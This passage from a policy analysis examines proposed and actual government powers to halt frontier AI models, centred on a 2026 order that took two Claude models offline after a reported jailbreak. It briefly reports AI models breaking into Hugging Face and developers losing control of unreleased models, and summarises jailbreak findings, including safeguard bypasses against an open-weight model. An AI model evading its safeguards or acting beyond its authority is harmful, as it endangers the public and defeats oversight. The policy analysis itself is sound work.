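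Under this definition, a test result could be enough for the secretary to act. If testers found that a model could shut down hospitals across a country and that its safeguards were easy to get round, the secretary could act before anyone tried to use it that way. Ability alone might not be enough, because a developer could argue that its safeguards kept the risk low, as OpenAI could have done in Astra's case. The bill sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so the secretary would have to decide whether, for example, a 1-in-10,000 chance was "material".

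The procedure has two stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. To continue the restrictions, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of fact. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

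If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging the danger, the secretary must apply them before making the written finding, though a provisional order doesn't require this. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer has met those conditions or the risk has passed.

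These protections are stronger than those in the Kill Switch Act, but the developer would have to wait for a court to examine the evidence. Except for constitutional claims, judges could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. A model that earns $5 billion a year earns about $616 million in 45 days, and a mistaken preliminary determination might cost its developer all of that.

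The FRONTIER Act's fine for disobeying is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. If the government counted one violation a day, 45 days of disobedience would cost this developer at most $450 million, less than it would lose by obeying. The Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day would come to $900 million over the same 45 days. The FRONTIER Act therefore relies more on its other penalties. A court would have to order the developer to comply, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

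The bill would also create an early-warning system for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require the secretary to act on the warning. Smaller frontier developers would not have to hire a verification organization, but the secretary could still issue orders against them.

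The secretary would consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would run the system. The bill provides no money for that office. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is more favorable and calls the emergency power unique.

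No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would probably prevent another order like the one in June if the government cited such a risk, but a president could still try to cite a different reason, such as a foreign policy interest.

The bill would also override parts of state law. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Trahan's office, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. States could no longer impose their own rules on transparency, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. The list of barred rules does not mention shut-down orders, so a state might keep the power to issue them but lose the audits it would use to decide when to do so.

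The House Energy and Commerce Committee was still considering the bill in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Like the Kill Switch Act, it will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### Proposals since September

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic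 Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Anthropic promoted its own draft bill in October. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and would have to act through a judge. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model. Outside evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not affect their independence.

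California's new recommendations, released on November 18, drew on advice from a group of experts including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the official announcement, proposes that the state set safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and have the power to order an immediate shut-down in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, explains that the shut-down power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, which would make it a last resort. California's legislature would still have to pass a law.

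The next day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would let states adopt stronger protections. Its sponsors are still working on the text.

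The table compares the EU's power with the main federal and state proposals.

| Power or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Is a test result enough? | Developer's right of reply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Systemic risk or a breach of the act | European Commission | Yes, if the measure is necessary and appropriate | Normally at least ten working days to respond | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
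| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Failure to meet the testing program's requirements | Department of Energy runs the tests | No, a bad result would not block release | No special procedure | At least $1 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | No, the incident must occur outside testing | Reconsideration and court review, while the order stays in force | Up to $20 million a day |
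| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, if it shows an imminent risk | Hearing, then court review of a final order | Up to $10 million a day, and prison |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | Federal government, powers undecided | Probably | Challenge in federal court | Undecided |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department, through a judge | Yes, if it shows an imminent risk | Before the judge | Unclear |
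| California's recommendations | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | State officials | Unclear | For legislators to set | For legislators to set |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government | Possibly, if the danger is immediate | "Due process", with bill text to follow | Civil penalties |

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have the strongest evidence, because they would be responding to something a model had done. But the Act would be little use against a biological weapon, where the first incident might be a pandemic. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let officials act earlier but on weaker evidence, since they would have to predict what people or models might do.

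### The case for a power to stop models

Some argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups wrote that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how far their voluntary promises go. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also voluntary.

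Lieu's main argument is that AI systems increasingly take actions on their own, such as making financial transactions, but no federal law requires their developers to be able to switch them off. A shutdown order would achieve little if the developer couldn't carry it out. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shut-down capability. The poll is good evidence that voters support this requirement, but weaker evidence that they want a particular official to control the shutdown.

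A statute could also protect developers. Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" against the Claude models. The government can evidently take a model offline without a law written for the purpose. If all the bills were rejected, developers could still face shut-down orders, but without the FRONTIER Act's deadlines, hearings and requirement to give reasons. Even someone who distrusts the government might therefore prefer a statute that limits how it uses this power.

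In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training before a model is finished. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside AI companies. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

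Acting during training makes sense if a model can do harm inside the company, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. It would also cause less disruption, because no customer depends on an unfinished model. But officials would have less evidence, because the model's abilities would still be changing. A compulsory waiting period would avoid part of this problem by giving testers time without requiring anyone to prove that the new model was dangerous. A common rule would also keep a careful company from losing ground to its American competitors by waiting.

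### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Anthropic could benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. Compulsory audits and evaluators inside the company are the most likely to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this by reserving its most expensive duties for the largest developers.

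The charge is less convincing against the shut-down power itself, because Anthropic's most capable models would be among the first that officials examined. But Anthropic also has an interest in limiting that power. Its October draft came four months after the government took two of its models offline, and it would restrict the government to a narrow set of emergencies. That isn't a reason to reject the draft, but legislators should consider whether its limits protect the public as well as they protect Anthropic.

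Some critics think those limits are too strict. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the draft would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, and Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, also questions the figure of 50. The threshold applies to the harm a model might cause, so the government would not have to wait for 50 people to die. Anthropic didn't invent the figure, which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also use to define a catastrophic risk.

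The critics still have a point about smaller disasters. If tests showed that a model was likely to cause an accident that killed 20 people, the FRONTIER Act would not allow an order, because 20 deaths is below its threshold. The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold of 10 deaths, but the deaths would have to happen first. The FRONTIER Act also would not clearly cover a model that helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, because no single incident would reach $1 billion, even though the total would be $2 billion. Legislators could lower the threshold for mild measures, such as restricting one function, and keep the higher one for a complete shutdown.

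The opposite worry is that officials could use a vague emergency power too freely. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would justify a shutdown order, who could issue one, and whether anyone would have tested the procedure beforehand. Officials could apply the phrase "serious and immediate danger" to a model that was helping someone make a virus, or to one that had embarrassed the government. Courts might also strike down an order that punished a company for what its model said.

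The FRONTIER Act answers part of this objection by defining the harm, but the secretary could still abuse provisional orders by keeping a model offline for weeks on a preliminary view that no court had examined. The bill does forbid a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

Naming a particular test and score in the law would make the trigger clearer to developers, but the test would be easier to game and might soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act's published methods are a reasonable compromise, since the Commerce Department could update them without a new law and developers could read them in advance. But the bill does not require the department to publish any, and until it did, the secretary could make even a final finding without a technical assessment.

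## The American order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The department acted because of a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards, not because of a score on a capability test.

### A voluntary system that wasn't ready

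Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models before release. Officials had been worried since April, when Anthropic announced that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) notes that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

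*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and would choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order did not authorize the government to require a licence for releasing a model.

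Anthropic released its two models on June 9, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two shared one underlying model, like the later 5.2 versions, but Fable, the public version, had stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Even without a finished framework, the US government had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, as had the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations. They spent thousands of hours in total, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

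### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reports in *A warning from Amazon* that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to look for weaknesses.

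Officials and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then had several calls. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

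The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return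 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and kept the restrictions on Fable.

The department lifted its controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US institutions while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others, so the government still had a say in who could use it.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of danger. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint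 research.

### Where the accounts conflict

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had seen only a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a program's code and fix its flaws.

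The public evidence favors Anthropic on this point, though much of it comes from the company. The think tank R Street quotes a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and thought they contained only questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government has not published technical evidence to the contrary.

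Anthropic also argued that other public models could do the same things. It later tested several and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of ability. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic had tested whether other models could reproduce what Fable produced for Amazon, while officials were worried about what else a jailbroken Fable might do. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, but officials would have needed more than a day to check that.

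The hardest dispute to settle is whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a threat to national security before it was given 90 minutes to pull its newest model.

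Politico reported that Amodei spent the calls arguing that the jailbreak was narrow. If so, Anthropic knew about it before the letter arrived, but officials may have taken his argument about its severity as a refusal to act. Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei rejected a specific request to fix it.

### An export law applied to a chatbot

The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It allows the Commerce Department to notify a company privately, through an "is-informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new regulation.

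Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, including those living in the United States without permanent residency. Rozenshtein calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

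Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter didn't match the rule it cited. The rule covers military-intelligence users linked to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order also applied to a hospital in Britain. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses concerned the department.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the trained parameters or source code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American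 technology, which suggests many members doubted the existing law covered it.

The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer containing information needed to build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. This argument would support restricting dangerous answers better than it would support banning foreigners from using a model for harmless tasks. He considers the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard essay, written after the letter became public, calls it "novel and uncertain". A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges that authority.

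### Reasons to act quickly

The government had a reasonable case for acting, even if Amazon's examples were harmless. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept Fable's hundreds of millions of users from using the same abilities. On June 12, officials had a report of a gap in those safeguards and did not know how large the gap was. The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

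Officials may also have had information that they couldn't share. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor didn't know what evidence they had. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was correct, waiting a week for a fix could have done more harm than briefly taking the models offline.

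Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's legal argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern dual-use capabilities such as frontier models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, strongly criticizes the administration but accepts that another government might have taken similar action.

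The order was effective in the short term. The models went offline about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic had a stronger safeguard in less than three weeks. Anthropic might have built one anyway, but the order made it urgent and gave the company a reason to offer the government more access to future models.

### What the procedure lacked

The government published no standard for imposing or lifting the ban. It evidently did not require perfect safeguards, because it let Fable return with a classifier that still misses Amazon's technique in a small fraction of cases. But another developer couldn't tell whether catching the technique 95% of the time would have been enough, or whether the promises of future access mattered more.

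Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, that standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases, because no company can prevent every jailbreak. The warning was exaggerated as long as officials applied the standard only to models with Mythos's level of ability. It becomes more realistic as other developers reach that level, and OpenAI appears to have done so with GPT-6 Astra.

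Anthropic is now drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, because the request was simple. A government could use a scale like this to decide whether to ask for a fix or order a withdrawal, but it would need its own testers, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models.

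Anthropic also complained that officials gave it only verbal evidence. Maldonado adds in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that there was no set time to fix the problem and no clear way to appeal. Maldonado recommends the procedure security researchers already use for software flaws, in which they report the flaw privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it, and escalate only if the repair fails.

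Maldonado argues that the return of Mythos to about 100 institutions proves the government had narrower options. That is weak evidence, because Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners from the start. Fable's new classifier is a better example of a narrower option, since it sends risky requests to a weaker model and leaves the rest of the product available. The classifier took time to train, but Anthropic might have built a cruder filter sooner, such as one that sent every security question to Opus 4.8.

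Some critics think the order made computer systems less safe. Turner reports in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* that more than 50 cybersecurity professionals asked the government to lift the ban because defenders were losing a useful tool while attackers kept improving theirs. The think tank CEPA objects that the order took Fable offline even though Anthropic had let the American and British governments review it before launch. Testers can't find every weakness, so a successful review shouldn't protect a model forever. But if developers who cooperate don't at least get a written explanation and some time to respond, other companies have less reason to cooperate.

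The lack of an explanation also made it harder to rule out a political motive. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, although Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that it was worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

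### Informal control since June

On June 25, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone but agreed to the request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes the company's objection to making the arrangement "the long-term default".

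OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House chose among the proposed customers. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the limited launch, on July 9.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source saying that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", which is consistent with the executive order's ruling out of compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models after a disagreement with the same officials, so a request from them would be hard to treat as optional, even if nobody repeated the threat.

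Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was also choosing which companies got early access to new models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. The White House again said it did not approve releases.

The voluntary framework was finished in early August, but the White House kept it secret. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and excludes open models. Officials from several agencies share the review. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes them harder to game, but that doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was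 still unpublished on September 10.

In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* said the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public record clearly supports the complaint about criteria. "Regularly" is harder to confirm, because the only known cases by then were the withdrawal of the two Claude models, the delay to GPT-5.6 and the limits on who could use Mythos. There may have been others, since a private request leaves no public order. ARI wants the government to have an emergency power that lapses after 72 hours unless officials ask a court to extend it. Under that rule, the Anthropic order would have expired on the evening of June 15 unless the government had gone to court.

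In September the White House extended its requests to safety testing, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems are secure before the companies share the models with partners. The UK institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so a long American review could leave the institute less time to find weaknesses before a model's public release.

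## What a shut-down order can and cannot reach

Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on the evening it received the Commerce Department's letter because it controlled access to them. But a model that customers can't reach may still be running, and its parameters still exist.

### What has to stop

| Step | Who can do it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off users | The developer, within hours | The running model, which staff can still use |
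| Remove cloud partners' copies | Each cloud company | Copies held by any company the order didn't name |
| Stop the computers running the model | The developer or the data center's operator | The stored parameters, so the model can restart |
| End private installations | The customer, unless the developer kept a remote lock | Any copy the customer saved |
| End internal use | The developer's managers | The parameters and anything staff built with the model |
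| Delete the parameters | Everyone who has a copy | Forgotten backups, stolen copies and the knowledge needed to train the model again |

Officials can easily check the first step, since anyone can see whether a model answers. Internal use is harder to observe. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones, and outsiders would have needed access logs or an on-site inspector to know whether the Americans were still using the models. An order that didn't cover internal use would not address dangers like the Hugging Face break-in.

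If a developer refused to comply, a government could turn to the companies that run the data centers. Amro Awad of the University of Oxford says that foreign cloud companies own most of Britain's computing infrastructure and operate it through a "control plane", the system that manages the servers. If those companies or their governments restricted access, servers on British soil could become unusable. American officials might therefore be able to stop a model running in London by ordering a cloud company in Seattle to cut off access.

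Deleting the parameters is the hardest step to reverse, and usually a bad idea. Investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong, and Anthropic couldn't have brought Fable back on July 1 if it had deleted every copy. Officials could instead require the developer to keep the parameters in sealed storage and record who opens them. Deletion makes more sense if someone is likely to steal the parameters, because a government can't switch off a stolen copy.

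### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's parameters permanently loses the ability to control who uses the model or to withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute. The European Commission can order a recall, but it has no list of who downloaded a copy.

The Chinese company Z.ai faced this problem in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, this included a safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Z.ai then published the parameters under a licence that lets anyone modify and share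 them. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, later bypassed the safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

An order could still make such a model less convenient to use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, so people without powerful hardware need a hosting company to run it. A government could order hosts and download sites in its territory to drop the model. That would hinder casual users more than organized attackers, who can buy or rent the hardware. The effect might also be brief. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

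For these reasons Maldonado would put any testing requirement for open-weight models before publication. Testers should examine such a model without its safeguards, since some people will use it that way. Testers may have little time to do this. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its parameters by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before that deadline, and found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Even so, neither the British nor the American government could order a Chinese company not to publish.

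Governments have more options against a model hosted abroad. They can forbid domestic companies from buying access, block the service, impose sanctions or ask the provider's own government to act. Large companies would mostly obey, though individuals could get around a block. It would make sense to use the same trigger for foreign and domestic models and change only the remedy. A ban on all Chinese open-weight models would be much broader. Nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to impose one, warning that broad restrictions could raise costs and reduce competition, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

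### How long a withdrawn ability stays scarce

Withdrawing a hosted model keeps its abilities scarce only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. The best recent estimates put the lag between hosted and open-weight models at about three to ten months, depending on what researchers measure.

For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI estimated four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.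 Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones.

The lag starts when the hosted model comes out, so a later order gains less time. The table subtracts the model's time on the market from three possible lags.

| Lag of open-weight models | Order in the first week | Order after 2 months | Order after 5 months |
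|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka, general ability) | About 3 months | 1 month | Nothing |
| 6.5 months (Barry, cybersecurity) | About 6.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 9 months (private tests) | About 9 months | 7 months | 4 months |

These figures are based on the assumption that no other hosted model has the same ability, which was doubtful even in June. Eleven days after the order, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newly upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

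A withdrawal might also gain more time than the table suggests, because open-weight developers can no longer distill a hosted model's abilities once it is offline. But they can catch up quickly even after a large advance. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. By September, GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, according to Fasano and colleagues. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run. In one of AISI's simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 for an estimated $46 a run instead of $85.

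The extra months are valuable if defenders can use them. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A complete shutdown would have gained the same time but taken that tool away from them. Defenders also have to get fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

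A few months would probably help less against a biological weapon, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The lag in biology could also differ, since these estimates cover only cybersecurity and general ability.

### Hospitals, companies and security teams

Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that after the June order, the British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The British government asked for an exemption, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes a source close to the president as saying there was "zero chance" of one.

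The damage was probably limited, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A shutdown would do more harm to a hospital that had used a model for a year. Its staff might have checked the model's accuracy on their own records and connected it to other software, and they would have to repeat that work with a replacement. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* advises organizations to identify which tasks depend on one model and confirm that a comparable alternative exists. Regulators could give hospitals a few extra days to switch, unless the model was dangerous even when hospitals used it.

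Each shut-down order could also make the next one less effective, because foreign customers can protect themselves by moving to models that Washington can't turn off. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

The skill that lets a model attack a program also helps security teams repair it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Baptista and Chen report a similar argument from Z.ai, which wants smaller security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change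 its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is a good argument against publishing a dangerous model but a weaker one for withdrawing a hosted model, because the provider of a hosted model can give access to the hospital's security team and refuse the gang.

### Milder measures

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) recommended that developers prepare to restrict a model quickly, either for everyone or only for some users or functions. The right restriction depends on where the danger comes from.

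If testers have found a gap in a model's safeguards that attackers probably haven't, and the developer knows how to close it, a repair deadline would be enough, and customers could keep using the model in the meantime. A deadline would not be enough if an attack were already under way.

Disabling a dangerous function works when officials can separate it from the model's other functions. Maldonado suggests putting extra safeguards on a model's ability to write exploits while the developer prepares a fix. But a programmer who wants to prove that a flaw is real may need almost the same code as an attacker, so even a narrow block would stop some legitimate work.

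Slowing a model's service helps when the harm depends on a large number of requests. TechRepublic reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a slowdown as well as a shutdown. Suppose an attacker needs 100,000 requests to search a large program for flaws. A limit of 100 requests an hour would stretch the search to about six weeks. An attacker with 50 accounts could finish in 20 hours, so the limit needs checks on who opens accounts. Even with those checks, it would not stop a single answer that explained how to make a virus more dangerous.

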